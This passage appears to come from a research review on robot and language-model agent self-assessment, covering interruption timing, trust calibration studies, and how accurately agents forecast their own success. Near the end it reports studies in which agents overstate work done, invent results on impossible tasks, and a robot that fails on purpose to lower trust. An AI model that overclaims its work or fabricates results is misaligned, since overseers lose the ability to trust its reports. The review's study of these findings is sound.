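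The advice about ground troops needs to be tested in an experiment, because it comes from the game in which the aircraft turned away from the command centre. Sequeira and colleagues saw similar scenes in other replays but do not say how many. A tester could override only the infantry's orders and compare the results with games without intervention. If the agent wins 60% of its games with aircraft and the override raises this to 70%, the tester would need about 350 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

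The report also applies only to this version of the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio say they set up training so that their agents would not reach optimal performance. A version with more training could have a higher win rate and different weaknesses.

### When to interrupt

A message during a task takes up somebody's attention, so it has to be useful enough to justify the interruption. Suppose a porter needs 2 minutes to check on the hospital robot, a failed run wastes 20 minutes, and a check prevents 80% of failures. Interrupting the porter saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 2 / (0.8 × 20), or 12.5%.

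The warning also has to arrive early enough. Norton and colleagues count the time needed to generate, deliver and understand the message. If the robot predicts a collision in 10 seconds and the porter needs 7 seconds to hear and understand the warning and another 20 to arrive, the robot should stop before calling for help. Speech or another sound suits a short, urgent message, while a screen is better for complex information or details that people may need later. Using both makes people more likely to receive the message but can also overload them.

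When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms, and people then have good reason to ignore its constant warnings. If only 2% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also gives alarms in 10% of successful runs, about five of every six alarms are false. A porter who responds to them all may start to respond slowly or not at all. Repeated warnings about a problem the porter already knows about also add work without new information.

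Designers can reduce the number of warnings by linking them to the user's decisions. Suppose the user would give the job to a porter if the robot's chance of success were below 70%. A fall from 95% to 85% would not change that decision, so the robot can record it without alerting the user. A fall from 75% to 60% would change the decision, which justifies an interruption. To avoid repeated alerts when the estimate hovers around 70%, the robot could warn the user below 65% and cancel the warning only above 75%.

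A surprising event gives the agent good reason to reassess its chances, but not always to interrupt the user. In StarCraft II, Sequeira and Gervasio found high Incongruity, their measure of surprise, when the agent gained aircraft or the enemy received reinforcements. An alert for every large surprise would therefore interrupt the user for good news as well as bad. The agent could instead update its forecast after each surprise and alert the user only if the recommended action changes.

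## Whether self-reports lead users to trust and rely on an agent appropriately

A report helps only if the user acts on it when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. In experiments, people took more control from a robot after a low-confidence report and made fewer serious mistakes. They also tended to follow reports that the software had picked at random, so reports can also mislead people.

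### The argument for self-reports

Designers can test an agent in only some of the conditions it will meet. Suppose a hospital that uses a robot opens a new wing, and a nurse has to decide whether to send the robot there. She cannot find the answer by inspecting the robot's policy, so she has to generalise from the runs she has seen.

People can usually judge what else a human porter can do from watching them work. A porter who can steer a trolley through a crowded corridor can almost certainly steer it through an empty one with a shinier floor, but a robot that manages the first may fail in the second. Israelsen and colleagues make this point by citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who remarked that people's ways of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" do not carry over to AI systems.

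Watching a robot for longer may not be enough for people to trust it appropriately. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot less reliable at different points in a run. The drops affected how much participants trusted the robot and when they switched its autonomy on or off. Overall, though, their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. An accurate self-report would give people better evidence, and would do so before the robot failed.

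A weakness of this argument is that users most need a report in conditions where neither the agent nor its reports have been tested. Israelsen and colleagues concede that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. Still, the report only has to be better than the user's guess, and the robot has records of hundreds of runs that the nurse never saw. Whether those records are enough for the new wing depends on how much it resembles the places where the runs took place.

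### Raising trust and making it fit

Conlon and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on the robot. More trust is not always better. Suppose the nurse gives the hospital robot a 60% chance of success on every job, but it actually succeeds at 90% of the 60 jobs that stay on one floor and 40% of the 40 jobs that need the lift. As before, a porter takes 6 minutes per job and a failed run wastes 20 minutes, so delegating to the robot saves time on average when its chance of success is above 70%. The table compares two messages, assuming the nurse believes them.

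| Message | Her estimate, one floor | Her estimate, lift | Average estimate | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 600 |
| "I am very good at deliveries" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 600 |
| Accurate report for each job | 90% | 40% | 70% | 360 |

The boastful report raises trust the most but saves no time, because the nurse now delegates the lift jobs too. It would still score higher than the accurate report on a trust questionnaire.

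*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) showed experimentally that maximising a person's trust in a robot did not always give the best team performance. The robot planned with a model that treated trust as something it could not observe directly, and it sometimes failed on purpose to lower trust to a more useful level. An honest report of low confidence might achieve the same thing without deliberate failure or deception.

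Researchers therefore need to measure what people believe about the robot as well as how much they trust it. *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021) did this with 202 online participants, who watched simulated robots move and then marked where each robot's hand could reach. Their score was the area both marked and reachable, divided by the total area marked or reachable. If a robot can reach 100 squares and a person marks 120, of which 80 are correct, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. Participants separately rated the statement "I trust the robot", so the study could distinguish trust in a robot from accurate knowledge of its reach.

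### The online study with 155 participants

In their 2022 study, which turned outcome assessments into verbal labels, Conlon and colleagues tested both trust and reliance. They recruited 155 people, aged 23 to 77, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a 31-by-8 grid. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. Participants could drive by hand, switch to automatic control or abort the task, and could change their minds at any time.

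Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris was a problem only under automatic control, when it made the robot slip into a neighbouring square, which might contain a crater.

Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. They therefore lost 3 points if they drove a 30-move route manually. If manual driving always succeeded, handing over the whole route would earn more points on average as long as the chance of failure was below 60%.

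The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of report and one kind of driver:

- **Informed reports** gave a label, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence, based on 100 simulations of that particular map.
- **Random reports** gave one of the same five labels, picked by chance.
- **Good drivers** followed the policy that the software had computed for the map.
- **Degraded drivers** followed it half the time and otherwise chose one of the four directions at random, so they picked the intended move 62.5% of the time.

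Participants did not know which combination they had. Everyone also completed a set of tasks without reports. After each set of four tasks, they rated the robot's capability and reliability on a standard trust questionnaire.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Good and degraded driving | Significantly fewer failures with good driving |
| Task outcome | Informed reports and none | Significantly fewer failures with reports, and more aborts |
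| Trust in capability | Good and degraded driving | Higher with good driving, by 1.13 standard deviations |
| Trust in reliability | Good and degraded driving | Higher with good driving, by 1.0 standard deviation |
| Trust in capability | Informed reports and none | Slightly higher with reports, not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Trust in reliability | Informed reports and none | Slightly higher with reports, not significant (p = 0.25) |

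### Fewer failures, more aborted tasks

The fall in failures is the study's most encouraging result, but it may be smaller than the paper suggests. Conlon and colleagues measure it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They report a V of 0.22 and call it moderate, but their test statistic of 19.8 and sample of 904 tasks give a V of only about 0.15. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each participant contributed several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

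Reports can reduce failures without increasing successes. The test compares successes, failures and aborts together, and aborts went up. For example, if 100 tasks without reports end in 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 aborts, and reports turn ten of the failures into aborts, the participants gain 20 points and save ten robots, but no more robots reach the goal. This is a clear benefit for an expensive robot on a search mission. When a robot is carrying medicine on a ward, an abort is useful only if somebody else can deliver the medicine.

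The informed reports were also flawed because, according to the paper's description, the simulations behind them used the intact policy, even for robots that would later choose half their moves at random. A degraded robot could therefore report "very good confidence" and then drive into a crater. Participants could learn from the reports how hard the map was, but not that the robot was faulty. Conlon and colleagues suggest that aborts rose because the reports gave people an idea of the task's difficulty. Reports that also covered the fault might have prevented more failures, but the study cannot show how many.

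### Why the trust ratings barely moved

Informed reports raised the capability rating by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while good driving raised it by more than one. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect only an increase. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.12 and 0.51.

Even these figures probably overstate the evidence for an increase, because the analysis must have counted each questionnaire more than once. The 155 participants completed at most two questionnaires each, or 310 in total, but the test of informed reports has 599 degrees of freedom, and degrees of freedom cannot exceed the number of observations.

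If the reports work, trust should rise on easy maps and fall on hard ones, so the average may stay the same. A small change in average trust is therefore not evidence against the reports. The questionnaire could not detect these opposite changes because participants filled it in after four tasks, which might include both easy and hard maps. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, similarly criticise ratings taken after a run because such ratings hide changes during the run and because people's first and last impressions can distort them. Conlon and colleagues offer another explanation for the small change, which is that participants rated how well the robot drove and did not think of its self-assessment as part of its performance.

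### Who drove after each report

The number of moves that participants left to the robot is better evidence of reliance than the questionnaire. For each task, the researchers calculated

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

This is 1 if the robot drives all the way and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, it is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

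Participants left significantly less of the driving to robots that reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than to those that reported "good" or "very good". This was true for informed reports alone and for all reports together. The "bad" and "very bad" reports also show that the study's software did not use the paper's faulty score formula.

With informed reports alone, it is uncertain whether the label influenced who drove. A "very bad" report usually came with a difficult map, and participants might have taken the controls anyway once they saw craters nearby. Random reports remove this problem because their labels had no connection with the map. Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate, so the label itself seems to have influenced who drove.

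Participants still used automatic control in some tasks with low-confidence reports, though much less often. The researchers suggest looking for a bias towards automation. The bonus rules offer a simpler explanation, since using automatic control could earn more on average even with a 50% chance of failure. Participants could also let the robot drive the open stretches and take over only near debris. We can't tell whether participants relied on automatic control too much without the robot's actual failure rate for each label.

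### Accurate information or any report at all

The comparison of failures left out the random reports, so it cannot show that the accuracy of informed reports caused the improvement. Any message about confidence might have made participants more careful. A fair test would compare informed with random reports, because both groups read the same kind of message in the same place. If informed reports reduced failures from 20% to 15% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 900 independent tasks in each group, considerably more than the study had.

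The results on control make it likely that accuracy matters, since people who follow every label will do better with accurate labels than with inaccurate ones. In the hospital example, a nurse who follows accurate reports uses 360 staff minutes. If she follows reports that recommend the robot for a random half of the jobs, she uses 600 on average, the same as with no report. Bad reports do the most harm to users who already know when to rely on the agent. If the nurse had learned from experience to keep the robot out of the lift, following the random reports would add 240 minutes on average.

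A second paper by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, reports better performance, better-informed choices about when to use automatic control, and increased trust. According to the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, both papers come from the same study of 155 people, so the second does not count as a replication.

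Israelsen and colleagues' long paper describes a separate, earlier trial that used the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang. The researchers showed 255 online participants a series of random maps and asked them to authorise or cancel each delivery. Some participants saw reports on the likely outcome, the quality of the truck's planning or both, while a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for completed deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they cancelled.

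Participants who received both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than those in the other groups. The benefit here was more completed work, not only fewer disasters, which answers one of the doubts about the grid study. The result also suggests that the content of the reports mattered, since participants with only one report did worse. But a second report may also have made participants pay more attention, and the trial did not include random reports to rule this out.

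Trust was slightly higher in the group with both reports. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase as a sign that participants adjusted their expectations to a difficult task instead of simply being impressed by the reports. That is plausible, but a small increase could also mean that the reports hardly affected trust. Comparing each participant's expected success rate with the truck's actual rate would distinguish these explanations.

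### Reports that change during a task

In both trials, participants received a report before the robot set off. There is much less evidence about reports that change while the robot is on its way. The event-triggered work from January 2024, which Israelsen and colleagues list among their studies with human participants, was the ten-run demonstration in which the first author supervised the robot. Conlon and colleagues call it a proof of concept and write that full studies with human subjects are still needed. The robot also could not get around the obstacle by itself, so the right response was obvious.

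*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* is a more demanding test, with 21 participants and a real ground robot. The robot predicted its competence before the mission and updated the prediction during it, while participants also had other tasks to do. This is closer to a nurse's situation, because watching the robot takes her attention away from patients. The project page describes the design but gives no results. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) have since taken competency-aware robots to the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah, in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*.

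### Users who ignore the report

Users may stop reading a robot's reports when they are busy or have already formed an opinion of it. There was little sign of this in the grid study, but its conditions made it easier for participants to keep paying attention. The report appeared just above the map, participants had passed a quiz on the instructions, and they completed only about eight tasks. A nurse who reads "good confidence" forty times a week will probably stop noticing it.

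Designers can make the report harder to overlook by having it determine what happens next. The hospital robot could leave at once when its chance of success is high and wait for the nurse to confirm when that chance is below her threshold. Conlon and colleagues suggest an intermediate response, in which the supervisor watches more closely, without taking over, when the agent reports "fair" confidence.

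Ignoring a report can be sensible. If a robot has reported high confidence all week but kept getting stuck in the lift, a nurse is right to judge it by its record instead of its report. Researchers who count every departure from the report as a mistake would penalise her good judgement, so they should score decisions by their results.

### Reports that persuade without informing

The opposite danger is that users believe a report because of how the agent presents it. *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and a robotic dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a coded sentence. The researchers independently varied whether the dog found the right items or made frequent errors, and whether it engaged with its partner or stayed distant.

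If attentive behaviour can win trust for a robot that makes mistakes, friendly and fluent wording might win trust for a poor forecast. The study of the robot with the jammed gripper did not test this, because every reason the robot gave was true. In the grid study, random labels influenced people even without eloquent wording, and a language model can add a detailed, plausible explanation to any number.

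Users may discover that an agent overstates its abilities, but slowly. Suppose the hospital robot reports a 90% chance of success on jobs where it succeeds 70% of the time. A nurse who becomes suspicious if at least three of the first ten jobs fail has a 62% chance of catching the problem. She would also have a 7% chance of wrongly suspecting a robot that does succeed 90% of the time. By the time she catches the problem, she has already had to deal with the failures, and a new colleague has to discover it from scratch.

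A better safeguard is to check the reports against the delivery log before anyone relies on them and to show the result beside each new report, for example "of the last 100 jobs given a 90% chance of success, 71 succeeded". Trials could also borrow the design of the experiment with the robotic dog. Researchers would vary the accuracy of the report and the fluency of its wording separately, then check which one influences people's decisions.

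### Trust after a wrong report

A single failure can do lasting harm to trust. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that people trusted a robot guide significantly less after it failed once in a navigation task. Conlon and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may also rely less on a robot after an unexpected failure, even for tasks it can do. Robinette and Wagner studied bad guidance rather than bad forecasts, but users may react the same way to a robot that predicts success and then fails.

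Even a perfectly calibrated agent will sometimes fail after forecasting a high chance of success. If the hospital robot truthfully gives 20 jobs a 95% chance each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will fail. When that happens, the forecast will seem wrong to the person waiting for the medicine, even though it was accurate. The robot can at least prepare her for a failure by giving the chance as a frequency, such as "about one in 20 of these deliveries fails". Giving no forecast doesn't avoid the problem, because then every failure comes without warning.

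Sometimes the loss of trust is deserved. If the robot predicted success on a wet floor that its world model did not cover, the nurse should trust it less on wet floors but has no reason to trust it less on dry ones. A follow-up report could make this clear by naming the condition that the forecast failed to account for and showing that the robot's record in other conditions is unchanged. The trials described here did not test whether such an explanation limits the loss of trust to the condition it names.

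### From a simple game to real work

The grid study used a small map, short tasks and a robot whose ability stayed the same. Conlon and colleagues note that their control proportion assumes this. If the robot's competence changes halfway through a task, an average over the whole task can hide that the participant took over too late.

The stakes were also low and easy to compare. Every participant knew they would lose 5 points for a failure and 3 for an abort. A nurse has no such point values when weighing a late painkiller against a blocked corridor, so two nurses might make opposite decisions from the same report and both be right.

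Simple tasks have the advantage that researchers can give people random reports and degraded robots in a game, which would be unacceptable on a ward. Only this kind of manipulation can show that a label changes behaviour, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. Claims about more complex systems still go beyond the evidence. Conlon (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, argues that self-assessment can match operators' expectations to an aircraft's ability to meet its mission goals. The supporting results concern how well the assessment tracks the aircraft's ability and how much computation it needs, not whether operators make better decisions. Testing that would take a trial in which operators fly missions with accurate reports, misleading reports and no reports.

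## How well language-model agents predict their own success

An agent built on a language model can write programs and run commands, and when asked how likely it is to complete a task, it will give a numerical estimate. Developers train the underlying model first to continue text and then further, partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. In most experiments so far, the agents' estimates were much too high, and they often only weakly predicted which tasks the agents would complete.

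An agent can forecast its success fluently without using any knowledge of its own abilities. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Rewarding the model for passing tests does not correct this, because working code earns the same reward whether the model forecast a 30% or a 95% chance of success. A model may still learn from its training text which programming problems people find hard. Its forecasts would then be informative, but they would reflect knowledge of the tasks rather than of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves is generic. It found that more capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge over smaller ones.

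### How researchers test a forecast

Researchers ask the agent for the probability that it will succeed at a task, let it attempt the task, and check the result, usually with tests that the agent cannot see. They repeat this over many tasks. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so an agent that forecasts 80% on average and succeeds at 50% of its tasks is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers can also ask for the probability during or after the task.

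An agent can get a good discrimination score without being able to foresee its own mistakes. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), scores pooled over many tasks mix foresight with the difficulty of the task and the agent's progress through it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at easy tasks and 20 of 100 at hard ones. If it forecasts 90% for every easy task and 20% for every hard one, its AUROC is 0.85, even though its forecasts don't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

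### Forecasts before short programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve a task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The instructions warned that a failure after a confident forecast would have very serious consequences. The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

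Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at (measured by AUROC), but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. In the Claude family, however, stronger models were steadily less overconfident and appeared to have higher AUROC, although most Claude models still had lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

### Accepting or declining paid work

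In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing.

Suppose a model gives a contract an 80% chance of success. By that estimate, accepting earns 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 on average, so the model should accept. If the true chance is 40%, accepting loses 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20 on average. The mistake is in the model's estimate, since its decision follows correctly from it.

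Barkan and colleagues found this pattern in all the models. For a given level of profit so far, a model usually accepted contracts above some stated probability and declined those below it. They used these thresholds to work out how much each model appeared to value money:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, u(w) is the value the model places on it, and p is the threshold at which accepting and declining are equally attractive. The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. If the threshold is 70% at a profit of zero, u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so the model acts as if losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models showed some aversion to risk.

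The evidence for rational decisions is weaker than it may appear. The researchers also checked that each model valued more money above less, but their method guarantees this result. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = (1 − p)/p × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so every step has the same sign as the one before it, whatever the thresholds between 0 and 1. The real evidence is that the models kept to a threshold. Even this is easy for a model that accepts 95% of contracts, since a threshold of zero then fits 95% of its decisions. Each model also wrote its decision straight after its probability, which encourages the two to agree. The apparent aversion to risk may partly reflect the instructions, which told models to decline any contract they were not confident about.

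Other studies suggest that agents are too willing to take work on. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between solving a query themselves and delegating it. Every model kept more queries than it could answer correctly, and some kept nearly every query. The paper adds that a model could keep the same number of queries as it can solve and still choose the wrong ones. If it can solve 60 of 100 queries and keeps 60, it might be able to solve only 20 of the ones it keeps.

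An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered programming tasks so that nobody could properly complete them, for example by requesting eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also stopped without inventing a result and gave the correct reason in only 26.

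The researchers then searched for a better harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and controls when it stops. On the tasks used for the search, the share of correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. The results of a similar search on retail customer-service tasks did not carry over to new tasks, where the share of correct responses to impossible tasks stayed at 25% and the share of possible tasks completed fell from 59% to 28%. Completion did not fall this way when the search rewarded both correct responses to impossible tasks and completion of possible ones.

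### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported bug in an existing program. The agent could use up to 70 tool calls, such as commands that read files or run code. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task.

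More information did not reliably improve the forecasts. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Four models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first step. The models that used private reasoning did no better than the others.

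The Sonnet models' discrimination between successes and failures first rose and then fell below its starting level. It rose because their confidence grew quickly on problems they went on to solve. Their confidence then rose slowly on problems they would fail, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Some Sonnet models improved again when they reflected on their finished answers.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend in average confidence. They used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro and three models: GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent worked on each problem, and a second agent based on the same model read the partial work and estimated the first agent's chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three quarters of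 the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%.

These drops in confidence were of little use as a warning of failure. For both GPT and Claude, confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones, so stopping Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply could have ended many good attempts. Gemini's results were more promising, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

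The two studies differ in their models, problems and methods, so they do not show exactly why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The difference may be partly because Kaddour and colleagues' second agent looked for signs of confusion in another agent's partial work, while Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work as they were doing it.

### Reviewing finished work and looking for bugs

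Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts before and after the task. Beforehand, the forecasting agent could read the program's files but not change or run anything. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed fix. In a fourth condition, they told the agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps in the fix before estimating the chance that it was correct.

The table gives the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

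| Model | Actual success | Before the task | After the task | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's forecast of 77% after the task was 55 points too high. Its forecasts before the task were worse, because it gave nearly every problem a close to 100% chance of success. The Brier scores for the nine combinations in the table ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. A constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, would have beaten all of them.

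After seeing the fix, the agents seem to have been slightly worse at distinguishing problems they had solved from those they had not. The researchers suggest that a plausible fix distracted the agents from the problem's difficulty. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat-looking fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. All three models showed this decline in accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant, since 100 problems are too few to measure them precisely.

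Looking for bugs made every model less overconfident. For example, one failed fix was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra book identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw that the fix added the identifier to the search and gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would remove the identifier from the results and gave the fix a 25% chance. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per problem, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

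An agent can appear more realistic just by lowering all its forecasts. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points for correct fixes and 12 for incorrect ones, so it did not help GPT tell them apart. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that Gemini and Claude found useful evidence, although the differences were not statistically significant.

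Asking several models for a forecast may not help. Before the task, all three models predicted the same result for 87% of problems, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of problems, and 38% of these shared predictions were right.

Models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in their own multiple-choice answers than in answers from a user. But Kaddour and colleagues found no consistent preference in a smaller comparison of 25 problems, where GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's fixes higher chances of success than Gemini's. Both models were overconfident whichever fixes they judged.

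Agents may forecast better when asked narrower questions. A fix with ten independent requirements, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 60% chance of being right overall, so a reviewer who finds each part convincing can easily overrate the whole. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models gave unreliable forecasts for whole fixes, but their Brier scores improved sharply when they judged only the requirement that a reviewer had challenged.

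### Models from mid and late 2026

Overconfidence is still common in newer models but no longer universal. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, with two much smaller models on tasks completed by typing commands. Before starting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rewrite existing programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores from 0 to 100. It compared these estimates with the share of hidden tests that each program passed.

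| Model | Time of forecast | Forecast compared with result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Before | 13–15 points too high |
| Tmax-9B | Before | 22–24 points too high |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 38–41 points too high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | After | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | After | Consistently too high |
| Claude Opus 5 | After | Usually more than 10 points too low |

Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the pattern of overconfidence, but its low estimates do not show that it judges its work well. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so rating every program at about 86% would also have underestimated its average score. On one especially difficult program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half the tests.

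GLM-5.2's forecasts before the task had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the smaller models. This was better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. However, GLM-5.2 completed between 73% and 84% of these tasks, depending on the harness. It would probably have done better by forecasting its overall success rate for every task, which would score between 0.13 and 0.20.

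Predictions of running time show the same weakness. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. On average, Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 looked more accurate mainly because its usual guess happened to be close to its average running time. Newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also tended to overestimate how long they would take.

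Models do much better when they judge answers to questions, though a single answer gives a model fewer chances to go wrong than a long task does. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105, but one tester is not a reliable benchmark. Successive Claude Sonnet models improved from 0.251 for Sonnet 4 to 0.145 for Sonnet 4.6, which supports the trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models.

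Developers' own tests often measure something other than how well a model predicts its success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes an overconfidence test in which the model has to run an unfamiliar command. The model scores well if it reads the documentation first instead of guessing, and Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. This is good evidence of caution, but a model that checks its commands can still misjudge its chance of finishing a long job. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

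An agent's own checks may also give false reassurance. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, on programs they had to extend in stages. When an agent's final test of its own work passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. The rate fell to 24.5% after a failed stage. The agents seldom noticed their earlier errors and barely changed how much testing they did.

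Agents may also misreport how much work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing large collections of files. Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable together produced 128 incomplete reviews, and in 87 of these the agent explicitly claimed to have done more than it had. Neither a passed self-test nor an agent's statement that the work is complete is therefore proof of success.

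Forecasts can still be useful for deciding which tasks to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank tasks, but users cannot read it as a probability until it has been corrected against actual results.

### Showing an agent its past results

Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment also tested whether agents learn from experience. Each model could see its earlier contracts and decisions, along with its solutions and their results for the contracts it had accepted. The researchers ran 512 series of nine contracts, in which the model could solve half the tasks. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn $0.50 per contract.

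Some models became much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, which matches the share it could solve. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits considerably. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and still earned roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general ability did not guarantee better learning.

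The profitable models had mainly learned to be cautious. Their ability to tell which tasks they could solve improved only slightly, but caution can still raise profits. In an invented example, a model at first accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 90% of those it cannot. Its average profit is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.90, or about $0.03 per contract. If it raises its threshold and accepts 65% of the tasks it can solve and 35% of those it cannot, its profit rises to $0.15 because it makes better use of differences already present in its forecasts.

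All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% even after repeated failures. A short record can show that a forecast is much too high, although it cannot establish an exact success rate. For example, a model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each task would fail four or more of eight tasks only about 0.5% of the time.

The experiment probably made learning easier than it would be in ordinary use. The instructions told the models to remember their failures and treat them as signs of overconfidence. The researchers also chose tasks that either all or none of the original models could solve, so a model could do well by learning which tasks are generally hard, without learning anything about its own strengths. On the other hand, a model received no feedback on contracts it declined, so it got no evidence that it had become too cautious.

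A record of failures may also change how well an agent performs. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents succeeded more often when researchers removed earlier failed steps from the agents' context. Adding a long log of failures to improve an agent's forecasts might therefore make the agent worse at the task. A short summary might avoid this, but agents often ignored condensed summaries in the experiments on stored experience described earlier.

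*REHEARSE* (2025) uses a more specific summary. Its prompt includes a history of scores showing how well the model's earlier confidence matched its accuracy, and an instruction to adjust that confidence if it was too high or too low. The model therefore gets feedback on its forecasts as well as its answers. Developers who give an agent such a history would need to test it on new tasks and check that it does not reduce the agent's success rate.

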